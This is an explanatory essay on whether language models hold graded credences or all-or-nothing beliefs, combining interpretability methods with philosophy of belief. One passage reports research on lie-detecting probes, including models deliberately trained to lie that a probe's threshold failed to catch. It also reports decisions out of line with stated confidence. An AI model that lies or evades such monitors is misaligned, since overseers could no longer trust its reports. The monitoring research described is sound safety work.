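# Graded Credence or All-or-Nothing Belief Inside Language Models, and How to Test for Each

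## What are beliefs and credences, and how are they looked for inside a language model?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict how a text continues, and it answers a question by producing a likely continuation. A model that answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia may give the same answer when asked where some little-known Australian botanist went to school. If the user then asks "are you sure?", the model will probably confirm the first answer and qualify the second. Since both answers were the same word, the difference must lie in the computation behind them. That computation may carry a degree of confidence, high for the capital and middling for the botanist. Or it may sort claims into a few categories, with only the claim about the capital in the category for accepted claims.

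### Belief and credence

Philosophers draw the same distinction for people. Believing a claim outright means taking it to be true. *The relationship between belief and credence* (Jackson, 2020) describes the usual scheme, in which a person can believe a claim, disbelieve it (take it to be false) or suspend judgment (be in effect undecided). For example, someone might pack a picnic because they believe tomorrow will be sunny, but suspend judgment on whether a fair coin will land heads.

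These three attitudes don't distinguish more confident beliefs from less confident ones. Jackson believes both that 1 + 1 = 2 and that tomorrow will be sunny, but is much surer of the sum. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, usually on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Jackson's credence is about 0.9999 that 1 + 1 = 2, about 0.9 that tomorrow will be sunny, and 0.5 that the coin will land heads. Some philosophers think people have only beliefs or only credences, and those who accept both disagree about whether one is built out of the other.

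Credences are hard to observe even in people. An old proposal ties them to bets, so that if you would pay up to 80 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if it rains, your credence in rain is 0.8. Jackson, in *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, treats this as a useful but imperfect guide and cites a counterexample from the philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek. In it, a Zen monk is confident about which mountain stands across the valley but has no preferences, and so no interest in betting on it. Jackson advises psychologists to ask people how confident they are, though people can be wrong about themselves.

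It is controversial whether a language model has a mind, and so whether it can believe anything in the full human sense. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests avoiding this dispute by defining belief-like and credence-like states in an AI system loosely, by what they represent and what they do. In the same loose sense, a thermostat represents the room as being at 60 degrees, whether or not we call that a belief. With this definition, researchers can look for an answer to the question about Canberra.

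### What happens between the question and the answer

Most of today's language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each token, a layer uses the current vector and information from earlier tokens to compute an update, which it adds to the vector. The running total at each token is called the residual stream, and an activation is the vector a model computes at one layer and token. Chalmers uses a figure of 10,000 numbers per vector for Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model whose exact dimensions its maker, Anthropic, keeps private.

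After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of token *i* is e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all tokens *j*, where zᵢ is the score of token *i*. The software then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In the opening example, "Canberra" might have a probability of 0.98 after the first question and 0.35 after the second, with "Sydney" at 0.30. Software that always takes the most probable token would print "Canberra" both times.

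A model's activations exist only while it is running, but its weights, the numbers fixed in training, persist between runs. Chalmers compares this to the difference between a judgment someone is making now and a belief they still have when asleep. Researchers have mostly looked for credences and beliefs in activations, so their work concerns current judgments rather than lasting beliefs.

### Four places to measure confidence

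Confidence could show up in a model's activations, in its token probabilities, in what it states when asked, and in what it chooses to do. For a multiple-choice question, the token probability is the probability of the chosen letter, but for a free answer researchers have to average over several tokens, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answer recurs. Stated confidence may be a number ("80%") or a hedge ("probably"), which *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) treats as separate signals. Both are also strings of tokens that the model predicts, and nothing in the architecture forces them to match the probability of the answer they describe.

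The confidence a model states often doesn't match the token probability it gives its answer. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two across 30 models and eight classification tasks. Question by question, the average correlation was 0.135, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect positive one. This is partly because models trained to follow instructions tend to give nearly every answer a token probability near 1 and a stated confidence near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to correlate. The low correlation is therefore weak evidence that the two signals come from unrelated states.

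A model's choices can also be inconsistent with the confidence it states. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses λ points and abstaining earns nothing. If a model has credence *c* that its answer is right, its expected score from answering is c − (1 − c)λ, which is positive only when *c* exceeds λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 0.8 for a penalty of 4 and about 0.99 for a penalty of 100. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models these rules and found that they almost never abstained, however large the penalty. On a set of very hard exam questions with penalties of 10 and up, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 0.67, well below the 0.91 or more needed to justify answering. Its decisions to answer or abstain matched what its stated confidence implied only about a quarter of the time.

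More capable models look much more coherent, at least on other tasks. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 differently worded requests about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. The requests were for probabilities, decisions or bets. From part of the responses they inferred a single number between 0 and 1 for each case, as if it were the model's credence, and used it to predict the rest. For the strongest models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time. One plainly stated probability did over 90% as well as all the other responses combined. Weaker models did much worse. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found something similar in medical diagnosis.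 Models' actions carried information about the patient that their reported probabilities left out, but the gap was small for the strongest models.

These results are hard to compare directly with Wang and colleagues', because deciding whether to screen a patient is a different task from declining an exam question, and models may have strong tendencies about when to decline exam questions. But they do show that the four places don't always disagree in language models.

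### Reading activations and changing them

Statements, choices and often token probabilities are visible from outside. Activations need special tools, and the commonest is the probe, a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read some property off the activations. To build a probe for truth, they run a model on many statements whose truth they already know, save the activation **h** at some layer, and fit weights **w** and a constant *b* so that

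p = σ(**w** · **h** + b)

comes out near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. Here σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They then test the probe on statements it has not seen. The choice of examples matters a lot. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes a probe for correct answers whose builders used only questions that the model got right with its most probable answer, and paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. Otherwise the probe might have learned to tell questions the model can answer from questions it can't.

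Probes can also predict confidence itself. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, activations just before the answer accounted for 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in confidence computed from token probabilities. The activations also explained a good part of the variation in each measure that the other measure did not. This is consistent with both measures capturing only part of a richer internal state.

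A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. To show that, researchers have to change the activations and see how the model's output changes. One way is steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activations. Chalmers describes how Anthropic's researchers amplified a direction tied to the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, after which the model kept bringing up the bridge. Researchers could test a suspected confidence direction by steering along it and checking whether the model hedges less about the botanist.

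Activation patching instead replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another. In a 2022 experiment, which Chalmers also describes, Kevin Meng and colleagues gave a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and scrambled the activations for the tower's name until the model no longer produced "Paris". Then they restored the original activations piece by piece. Restoring activations in a middle layer had the largest effect in bringing "Paris" back, apart from restoring those in the last steps before the output. This suggests that information about the tower's location passes through that middle layer. One could likewise copy an activation from the capital question into the botanist question and see whether the hedge disappears.

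### Two ways of scoring confidence

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the frequency of being right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. Likewise, a well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident in its answers. Studies disagree about whether stated or token confidence is better calibrated, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that the result can depend on the method of measurement, even when the answers stay the same.

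AUROC measures how well a probe ranks examples. For a probe of correctness, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a probe scores three true statements 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.3. There are six pairs of a true statement with a false one, and the true statement scores higher in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

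Halving every score leaves the order unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.83, but a cut-off at 0.5 now labels all five statements false. A model can also be perfectly calibrated without ranking its answers. If it is right 60% of the time and always reports 0.6, its AUROC is 0.5 because it never ranks one answer above another.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found a real counterpart to the halved scores in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from some premises. Half did, but the model answered YES every time. A probe on its activations still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. The model's output score for YES minus its score for NO also separated them, with an AUROC of 0.89. This difference tended to be higher for valid conclusions, but it was above zero for all 1,200,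 which is why the model always answered YES. Raising the cut-off above zero, with no other change, increased accuracy from 50% to 81%.

### Number or verdict, and whose cut-off

People who build monitors for language models face the same choice of cut-off. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. In one test, the system stopped and said "I don't know" whenever a score passed a cut-off. Without the monitor, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of a set of factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter cut-offs raised accuracy on the questions it still attempted, but a meaningful reduction in hallucinations also lost about half of the correct answers. A hospital and a quiz team would want different cut-offs, which is a reason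 for the monitor to return a number and let them choose. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes writing the required confidence into the prompt, so that the model applies a cut-off set by the person asking.

A probe's threshold is also easy to set badly. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) re-ran an earlier lie-detecting probe whose threshold was meant to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary responses. The released code had set the threshold using scores for single tokens instead of whole responses. When they corrected this, the share of lies caught fell from 96% to 73.2%. They also tried the same kind of probe on models they had trained to lie. Its scores ranked lies above honest responses fairly often (median AUROC 0.75), but its threshold separated the two little better than chance, with 52% accuracy when honest and lying responses were weighted equally.

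All of this leaves the cut-off to the operator, which seems right for hallucinations but is harder to justify for lies. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. This definition doesn't settle whether a model lies when it asserts something false in which it has a credence of 0.4. If the model has only graded credences, someone outside it has to decide how low a credence makes a false assertion a lie, and any detector that outputs "lie" already has such a cut-off built in. If the model has its own threshold below which it stops treating a claim as true, the detector can misclassify what the model believes, and moving the detector's cut-off to suit the user may make it less accurate.

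Finding a switching point in a model's behaviour doesn't show whether that point belongs to the model or comes from the prompt. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 conclusions and would have switched to NO if the difference in scores had fallen below zero, but it would be odd to conclude that it believed them all. When Villuri and colleagues added four worked examples to the prompt, the scores shifted to fall on both sides of zero, and their ranking stayed largely the same. In Smolin and Wilder's study, weaker models switched at different levels of inferred credence depending on whether the prompt described a bet, a set of costs or a probability threshold, although the three were equivalent. The strongest model switched close to the point specified in the prompt.

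## Could a mind have only credences, or only beliefs?

Some philosophers, called belief-eliminativists, think people have credences but no outright beliefs. Others, called credal-eliminativists, think people have outright beliefs, and perhaps some looser states of partial belief, but no credences. These are the two simplest accounts of what a language model might contain, but some of the arguments for them depend on facts about people that may not be true of a model.

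### The case against belief

The main argument for belief-eliminativism is that credences already explain what people do. Weatherson (2016), in *Games, Beliefs and Credences*, illustrates the argument's appeal with a case, though Weatherson accepts both beliefs and credences. One parent asks whether a salad has nuts in it, and the other says no. When the first parent suggests packing the salad for their child's school lunch, the other wants to check, because a child at the school might have an allergy.

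Suppose this parent's credence that the salad has no nuts is 0.98 the whole time. At dinner, a right answer might gain 1 point and a wrong one might lose 5, so the expected value of saying no is 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 5 = 0.88. If a mistake in the lunchbox loses 200 points, the expected value of packing the salad is 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 200 = −3.02. The change in stakes is enough to explain the change in behaviour, even though the credence stays fixed. Explaining it with beliefs is more awkward. Weatherson holds that the parent believed the salad had no nuts and then stopped believing it, without learning anything new about the salad. A belief-eliminativist can reply that the parent never had this belief, only a credence.

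The philosopher Richard Jeffrey took roughly this line. In 1926 Frank Ramsey had shown how to work out someone's credences from their preferences, as long as the preferences meet certain conditions. Jeffrey (1970), in *Dracula Meets Wolfman*, wrote that Ramsey had "sucked the marrow" from the ordinary notion of belief. Clarke and Staffel (2022), in *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?*, debate how the two states relate, and Clarke calls Jeffrey's position a radical eliminativism, which gives up belief as obsolete and keeps credence because it is more useful. Jackson lists Patrick Maher, Stephen Stich and Richard Pettigrew as sympathetic to belief-eliminativism too. On this view, belief is a leftover of folk psychology, the everyday theory with which people explain each other's behaviour by what they think and want. (Some philosophers read Stich as denying credences as well.)

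Jackson also reports a dilemma from Mark Kaplan, known as the Bayesian challenge. If your beliefs support the same actions as your credences, the beliefs are superfluous. If they support different actions, you should act on the credences. This argument is good if the function of belief is to guide action, but much weaker if belief has some other function, such as settling a question so you can stop thinking about it.

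A problem for belief-eliminativism is that it leads to an error theory, the view that a whole way of talking is systematically mistaken. *Belief and Cognitive Science* (Moore 2021) gives the example of Alison, who is always charging around the office. A colleague explains that "she thinks it makes her look busy". If nobody has beliefs, that explanation is false, and so are many others that seem to work well.

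Moore distinguishes radical eliminativists, who expect neuroscience to replace folk psychology everywhere, even in how people understand themselves, from conservative ones. Conservative eliminativists think only that the concept of belief is too coarse for science, and are happy for everyone else to go on using it. Moore would keep the concept in science if it plays a direct role in theories that explain experimental results, and argues that it does so in research on how infants understand other minds. This makes the dispute partly empirical, but it doesn't refute Jeffrey, since a theory of infants might do as well or better with credences.

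### Is "belief" only a word?

Schwarz's 2026 blog post *Are credences beliefs about probability?* offers a way to avoid most of the error theory by comparing belief with desire. We want some things more than others, and decision theory represents the strength of each desire with a number. Every desire has some strength, so it would be confused to ask how these graded desires relate to our ungraded ones. Schwarz thinks belief may well be the same. We have an ungraded word "belief" and an ungraded concept, but we can't assume that they pick out an ungraded state. We can still ask how sentences containing the word relate to people's credences.

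On this view, the colleague's remark, "Alison thinks it makes her look busy", can be true because of Alison's credences. In the same way, some people are tall because of their height, without having an extra property of tallness in addition to it.

But beliefs can vary in strength without belief working like tallness. Clarke, who agrees with Andrew Moon on this point, compares belief to marriage. Some marriages are stronger than others, yet in every jurisdiction Clarke knows of, a couple is either married or not. A marriage has an entry in a register as well as a strength, so the question is whether the mind has anything like that entry, separate from a belief's strength. Schwarz's argument doesn't rule this out, but it puts the burden of proof on people who say the mind does.

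### The case against credence

Richard Holton argues for the opposite view, that "we cannot form credences at all", in a line that Jackson quotes. Holton thinks beliefs work like intentions. A family that fixes its plans in the morning gives up some flexibility, but in return its members can coordinate without constantly recalculating who will collect the children. Holton thinks that settling what is true has similar advantages. One can set out the argument as follows:

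1. A credence would be a state that represents a probability on a scale, responds to reasoning and new evidence, and guides action.
2. A mind that ran on credences would have to keep track of every open possibility, and of how likely each one is given the others.
3. People's memory and reasoning are too limited for this, so they settle most questions and then reason as if the answers were certain.
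4. When people do reason with explicit probabilities, the probability is part of what they believe, and is not the strength of the belief.
5. When people are simply unsure, their state need not have a numerical degree or even rank the possibilities, and it doesn't follow the probabilities they would assign.
6. So people don't have credences.

Probabilities quickly become harder to keep track of as the number of claims grows. There are 2ⁿ ways for *n* yes-or-no claims to turn out, so a complete set of probabilities for them takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers (the last probability follows from the others because they all add up to 1). For 30 claims, that is more than a billion.

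There is also some evidence that people round "probably" up to "certainly". In experiments by the psychologists Barbara Malt, Brian Ross and Gregory Murphy, some people read about a character who glimpses an animal that is probably a dog, and others read that it was definitely a dog. Both groups gave about the same probability that the animal chews slippers. The first group remembered that the animal was only probably a dog, but didn't use that information in their estimates.

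For the claim about explicit probabilities, Holton relies on a well-known mistake in medical reasoning. Suppose that 1% of women have breast cancer, that a scan is positive for 90% of women who have it, and that it is also positive for 9% of women who don't. The chance that a woman with a positive scan has cancer is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 0.09.

In a survey that Holton cites, fewer than one in ten experienced physicians correctly solved a problem like this. About half got it exactly right when the problem gave counts of women instead of percentages. With the numbers above, 9 of the 10 women with cancer and about 89 of the other 990 have a positive scan, so the answer is 9 out of 98.

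Holton argues that if people reasoned with credences, they should find percentages easier to work with than counts, but they find them harder. The percentages are already the credences they would need to apply the formula, whereas counts would first have to be converted. If people are instead doing explicit arithmetic on what they believe, counts should be easier, because the sum is simpler. Holton also notes that people say "I believe there is a 70% chance that it will rain" and don't say "I believe to the 70% level that it will rain".

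This is decent evidence about explicit probabilities, but it doesn't fully establish Holton's conclusion. As Titelbaum points out, degrees of confidence may exist even if statements about probability rarely or never express them. So the argument depends heavily on what happens when people are simply unsure.

Holton describes someone who has always believed that Brutus is honourable and then hears rumours to the contrary. This person doesn't denounce Brutus, but stops confiding in him so freely. Holton accepts that the attitude has changed, and calls the new state a partial belief. A live possibility, in Holton's definition, is one that a person takes into account in their reasoning and plans. You believe a claim outright if only its truth is a live possibility for you, and partially if its falsity is live too. Holton gives a tiny but non-zero probability to a meteor destroying the city tomorrow,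 but makes no plans for it, so this probability has no counterpart in Holton's attitude.

Weatherson agrees that explicit probabilities are part of what people believe, and adds that someone can think Richard III *probably* probably murdered his nephews. It is hard to see how to nest one degree of confidence inside another. But Weatherson also has a good reply, which is that people are more confident of some things than of others, and this relation is enough to rebuild credences. Suppose, following Ramsey, that three horses are racing, and you are equally confident in each and certain that exactly one will win. Having a credence of 2/3 in rain is then being exactly as confident that it will rain as that one of the first two horses will win. Weatherson concedes that the explanation lies in the comparisons and that the numbers are just a convenient way to talk about them. Schwarz similarly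 treats the scale from 0 to 1 as a convention, since one could equally use 0 to 100 or logarithms.

Holton treats "I am more confident of *p* than of *q*" as an ordinary remark about attitudes, so it is hard to deny that partial beliefs have at least a rough order. If they have such an order and it affects what people do, Holton's argument mainly rules out a very demanding kind of credence.

The same reply applies to Terence Horgan's objection to Bayesian epistemology, which studies how rational credences behave, usually those of an ideally rational agent, as Hájek and Lin (2017) note. According to Jackson, Horgan denies that real people have credences with exact values but accepts that they have levels of confidence. The denial is plausible, since few people could say whether their credence in rain next Tuesday is 0.31 or 0.32, or would think the question had an answer. But many epistemologists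 now allow credences to be vague, to cover a range or to be incoherent, and Horgan's objection doesn't apply to credences of that kind.

Jackson concludes that, on a broad enough notion of credence, almost nobody is a credal-eliminativist. Some people defend the view on a narrower notion, but that version is less surprising. Anyone who denied that people have degrees of confidence would also need an error theory, because "I'm fairly sure" is as much a part of everyday talk as "I think so".

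### Which arguments apply to a language model?

People may need all-or-nothing beliefs because their memory and reasoning are limited, as Holton argues, but that gives us little reason to expect a language model to turn its confidence into such beliefs. Every entry in an activation vector is already a number on a fine scale, so a graded value need not take more memory or computation than a yes or a no.

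A network's storage is also limited, however. At one number per entry, a vector of 10,000 numbers has room for a complete set of probabilities for 13 yes-or-no claims (8,191 numbers) but not for 14 (16,383). No model could hold such a table for everything it has learned. But a model can have a credence about the botanist's school without one, because it can compute a confidence when the question comes up and discard it afterwards. People could presumably do the same, which weakens the storage argument for them too.

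Holton also limits the argument to explicit beliefs, roughly those that people can bring to mind, put into words and use in reasoning about other subjects. Holton allows that unconscious systems, such as those behind perception, may use probabilistic information, but doubts that it makes much sense to ask whether they have credences. A model's activations may be more like these systems than like explicit beliefs. If so, researchers could find graded confidence in activations even if Holton is right about people.

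The distinction between believing in a probability and the strength of a belief doesn't depend on human limits, so it applies fully to models. A model can represent a coin as having a 50% chance of landing heads and be certain of that chance. It can also be undecided about where the botanist went to school. A probe that returns 0.5 in both cases might be measuring the coin's chance of landing heads in the first and the model's confidence in the second.

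Holton's view also suggests testing for stability. Someone who has formed a belief on excellent grounds may reasonably decline to reopen the question when they meet contrary evidence, even if knowing that evidence from the start would have kept them undecided. Someone who updates credences by the standard rule would end up with the same credences whichever evidence came first. So researchers could give a model the same evidence in different orders and see whether it reaches different conclusions. A difference would be only weak evidence of outright belief, though. Holton grants that credences could resist change and beliefs could change easily, and a transformer may give a sentence more or less weight because of its position in the prompt.

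Belief-eliminativists claim that beliefs aren't needed to explain behavior, which is easier to test in a language model than in a person. Nobody can hold a person's credences fixed and change only their beliefs, but researchers can at least try this with a model. If they found an all-or-nothing state, and changing it altered the model's behavior while its graded confidence and the stakes stayed the same, belief-eliminativism would be false of that model. If graded confidence and the stakes explained all of the model's behavior, there would be no reason to posit beliefs as well.

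The behavioural evidence so far is mixed. Smolin and Wilder succeeded with a single number per case, as a belief-eliminativist would expect of the strongest models. Stated confidence and the stakes don't explain the choices of the models Wang and colleagues tested. But a fixed habit of answering could, and such a habit is not a belief about any of the answers.

Some philosophers say that we believe things by giving them high credence, and others say that we have credences by believing things about probability. In *The Tale of Bella and Creda*, Sturgeon argues that these are different accounts of the mind, that at most one kind can be true of us, and that the difference is more than a detail of implementation, even if people built either way would behave the same. The argument is about people, but the same question arises for a model built on credences and a model built on beliefs that behave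 in the same way.

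## Can belief be reduced to high credence, or credence to belief?

Philosophers who accept both beliefs and credences disagree about whether one is more basic. Some explain belief in terms of credence (the credence-first view), and others explain credence in terms of belief (the belief-first view). Dualists think neither reduces to the other.

Jackson distinguishes three meanings of "reduces to". The first is identity, so that your belief that it will rain is just your high credence that it will rain. Identity is symmetric, so it can't by itself make credence more basic than belief. The second is supervenience. Beliefs supervene on credences if beliefs can't differ unless credences differ. The third is grounding, which adds an order of explanation. If credences ground beliefs, people have the beliefs they do because of their credences.

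Whether "reduction" means supervenience or identity matters if belief and credence always go together. Suppose a mind has beliefs and credences as separate states, and a belief appears whenever a credence reaches 0.95 and disappears whenever it drops lower. Its beliefs supervene on its credences, so anyone who means supervenience has to call this a reduction, while anyone who means identity can call it dualism. Jackson calls it weak dualism, in contrast to strong dualism, on which someone might believe a claim while having a low credence in it.

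### Belief as credence above a threshold

The simplest credence-first view is the threshold view, on which believing a claim just is having a high enough credence in it. Moon and Jackson (2020), in *Credence*, borrow Mark Kaplan's analogy that being a millionaire just is having enough wealth.

The threshold is hard to locate. Keefe (2024) points out in *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness* that anyone who picks 0.75 has to explain why it isn't 0.749. Critics of the view add that a vague threshold is no better, because the edges of the vague region would be just as arbitrary. Ted Shear and Branden Fitelson suggest a threshold of about 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio, for rational belief. Others argue that the threshold can be below 0.5. In a race with a dozen horses, for example, someone who says "I think horse number five will win" might give that horse only a 30% chance.

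The threshold might also depend on the stakes. Keefe describes someone who readily says the bank is open on Saturday, but holds back once a friend's life depends on it. This person has no new evidence and may be as confident as before. On a stakes-dependent view, their credence stayed the same while the threshold rose above it. This would also explain how Weatherson's parent could stop believing the salad had no nuts without learning anything about the salad. A stakes-dependent threshold seems less arbitrary than a fixed number, but it implies that you can lose a belief because of what someone else plans to do with it.

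The threshold view describes what belief is. According to the Lockean thesis, people should believe the things in which they rationally have a high enough credence, though some authors use the name for the descriptive view. Jackson points out that if believing something just is having a credence of at least 0.95, nobody can break a rule to believe exactly what they give a credence of at least 0.95. The Lockean thesis is only informative if people can break it. It therefore suits dualists better, unless there is one threshold for having a belief and a higher one for having a rational belief, which Jackson hasn't seen anyone defend.

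### The lottery and the preface

Suppose a fair lottery has 100 tickets, exactly one of which will win. For each ticket, your credence that it will lose is 0.99. If the threshold for belief is 0.95, you should believe that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on. Many philosophers also accept a closure principle: if you should believe *p* and you should believe *q*, you should believe *p and q*. Applied repeatedly, this principle implies that you should believe that every ticket will lose, even though you know that one will win.

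Raising the threshold to any value below 1 doesn't help. A threshold of 0.999 blocks the argument for 100 tickets but not for 1,000.

Threshold theorists often reply by giving up closure. The probability that *k* particular tickets all lose is (100 − *k*)/100. With a threshold of 0.95, you should believe of any five tickets that they will all lose, but you shouldn't believe this of any six. This is defensible because small risks add up. But people constantly reason from several beliefs at once, and on this view they can't assume that they should believe the conclusion.

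Even without closure, you believe of each of the 100 tickets that it will lose, and you also believe that some ticket will win. These beliefs can't all be true. Kenny Easwaran and Fitelson are willing to accept inconsistent beliefs like these. One can see why, since exactly one of the 101 beliefs is false and you have no idea which. If you gave up all your beliefs about individual tickets to become consistent, you would lose 99 true beliefs to get rid of one false one.

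Other philosophers think you shouldn't believe that your ticket will lose, no matter how large the lottery is. If they are right, a high credence isn't enough for rational belief.

The preface paradox is a problem for the other half of the Lockean thesis, that belief requires high credence. Suppose an author writes a careful book of 100 claims and has a credence of 0.99 in each. If the claims are independent, the author's credence that they are all true should be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. By closure, the author should believe that the whole book is correct, despite thinking it more likely than not that it contains a mistake.

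With a threshold of 0.95 and no closure, the author should believe each claim but not that they are all true. The author's credence that there is at least one mistake is 0.63, so they shouldn't believe that either. With 300 claims, that credence rises to about 0.95, and the author should believe every claim in the book and also that at least one of them is false. Many authors say roughly this in their prefaces and don't seem unreasonable.

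Jackson notes that one can avoid the lottery paradox by saying that high credence is necessary but not sufficient for rational belief, and the preface paradox by saying that it is sufficient but not necessary. Neither change avoids both paradoxes, but giving up closure does, which is a good reason for threshold theorists to prefer that option.

### The stolen phone

Giving up closure doesn't help with Lara Buchak's example, which Jackson quotes. You leave a seminar room to get a drink, and when you come back your phone is gone. Only Jake and Barbara were in the room, and you barely know either of them. If you know that men are ten times more likely than women to steal phones, your credence that Jake took it should be 10/11, or about 0.91. But Buchak and many others think you shouldn't believe that Jake took it, because you have no evidence about Jake in particular. We probably wouldn't convict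 him on this evidence either.

A credence of 0.91 falls short of a threshold of 0.95, but a small change to the example would put it over. If men were 20 times more likely than women to steal phones, your credence that Jake was the thief would be 20/21, or just over 0.95, and it would seem just as wrong to conclude that he did it.

Some threshold theorists reply that you should believe Jake took the phone, and that we can form rational beliefs from statistics alone. Believing it may seem worse than it is because we imagine accusing Jake, which requires more than believing he did it. Threshold theorists could also say that the stakes for Jake push the threshold above 0.95. But suppose a fairly reliable witness reported seeing Jake take the phone, and this left you with the same credence of 0.95. The stakes would be the same, yet most people would be much more willing to believe that Jake did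 it.

Others deny that bare statistics justify a high credence. They then need to explain what your credence should be. 0.5 is hard to defend, since it would ignore something relevant that you know.

Neither reply explains why the witness makes such a difference, so I think this case is harder for the threshold view than either paradox. But all three cases are directly about what people should believe. They count against the descriptive view only if people can actually have the high credence without the belief, or the belief without the high credence. A threshold theorist can insist that someone who is 95% confident that Jake did it already believes it, even if they say they don't.

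### Belief as credence 1

Another way to deal with these cases is to raise the threshold to 1. A threshold of 1 separates having some doubt from having none, so it isn't arbitrary. Closure also holds, because if *p* and *q* each have credence 1, so does *p and q*. On this view, you don't believe that your ticket will lose or that Jake took the phone, because you have some doubt about both.

If belief required credence 1, people would have hardly any beliefs, because they are hardly ever completely certain. If your credence that tomorrow will be sunny were 1, you should be willing to bet your house on it to win a penny. We also seem to be more confident of some beliefs than of others, which would be impossible if they all had credence 1.

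Clarke replies in *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)* that credences depend on context. In an example from the exchange between Clarke and Staffel, Staffel believes that the 9.30 bus will arrive in time for meetings at 10, and on most days plans as if nothing could go wrong. On a day when being late would be a disaster, Staffel treats the bus as merely very likely to be on time and takes an earlier one. On Clarke's view, Staffel's credence is 1 on ordinary days and lower on the important day, even though the evidence is the same. Someone who was certain about the bus would rely on it whatever the stakes.

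The philosopher Dylan Dodd argues more directly that belief requires credence 1. He says that to believe something is to represent it as being the case, and that a representation doesn't leave open that it is false. For example, a map that shows Amsterdam east of Paris doesn't leave open that Amsterdam is to the west. A credence below 1 does leave open that the claim is false, so Dodd concludes that such a credence can't be a belief.

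Keefe replies that "leaving open" changes its meaning during the argument. What the map shows is incompatible with Amsterdam being west of Paris, but the person who drew it may still wonder whether they got it right. Likewise, the content of a belief can exclude the alternatives even if the believer isn't certain of it. This seems right to me, and it removes the main reason to think that belief must involve certainty. Keefe thinks that "belief" is vague and that some states are borderline beliefs, so we shouldn't expect a precise threshold.

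### Belief and the whole credal state

On all these views, the only one of your credences that matters to whether you believe a claim is your credence in that claim. Dietrich (2021), in *Categorical versus graded beliefs*, explains why this causes trouble, using a theorem proved with Christian List. It concerns an idealised agent who has both attitudes and meets six conditions:

1. The agent's beliefs are consistent and include everything that follows from them.
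2. The agent's credences obey the laws of probability.
3. The agent may have any credences that obey those laws.
4. The agent believes everything that has credence 1.
5. At least some credences require the agent to believe something that isn't certain.
6. Whether the agent's credences require a belief in *p* depends only on the credence in *p*.

No agent can meet all six conditions unless the claims under consideration have very few logical connections. This holds even if the agent's credences only loosely constrain what it believes. A Lockean who gives up closure rejects condition 1, and someone who identifies belief with credence 1 rejects condition 5.

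Dietrich thinks most of the conditions are hard to deny, but sees two ways out. One is to replace probabilities with another graded measure, which orthodox decision theorists would dislike. The other is to give up condition 6 and let belief in a claim depend on credences in other claims too. Beliefs could then still supervene on credences, but only on the whole set of them.

Leitgeb (2014) developed a view like this in *The Stability Theory of Belief*. On this theory, a rational belief is a high credence that would stay high if you learned other things. Roughly, your credence in the claim must stay above some level, such as one half, whenever you learn something you don't already believe is false.

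We can apply this to the lottery. You know that some ticket will win, so you can't consistently believe of every ticket that it will lose. Suppose you believe that ticket 1 will lose and leave open that ticket 2 will win. Then your beliefs also leave open that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2. If you learned this, your credence that ticket 1 loses would become

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.5,

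because the two tickets were equally likely to win. This isn't above one half, so your belief wasn't stable. The same argument works for any other ticket, so you shouldn't believe of any of them that it will lose.

You might have a credence of 0.9 that your keys are in your coat, 0.06 that they're in your bag and 0.04 that they're in your car. Learning that they aren't in the bag would make the coat more likely, and nothing you could learn that leaves the coat possible would lower your credence that they're in the coat below 0.9. So the theory allows you to believe that your keys are in your coat, at 0.9, but not that ticket 1 will lose, at 0.99. No threshold for individual claims could give that result.

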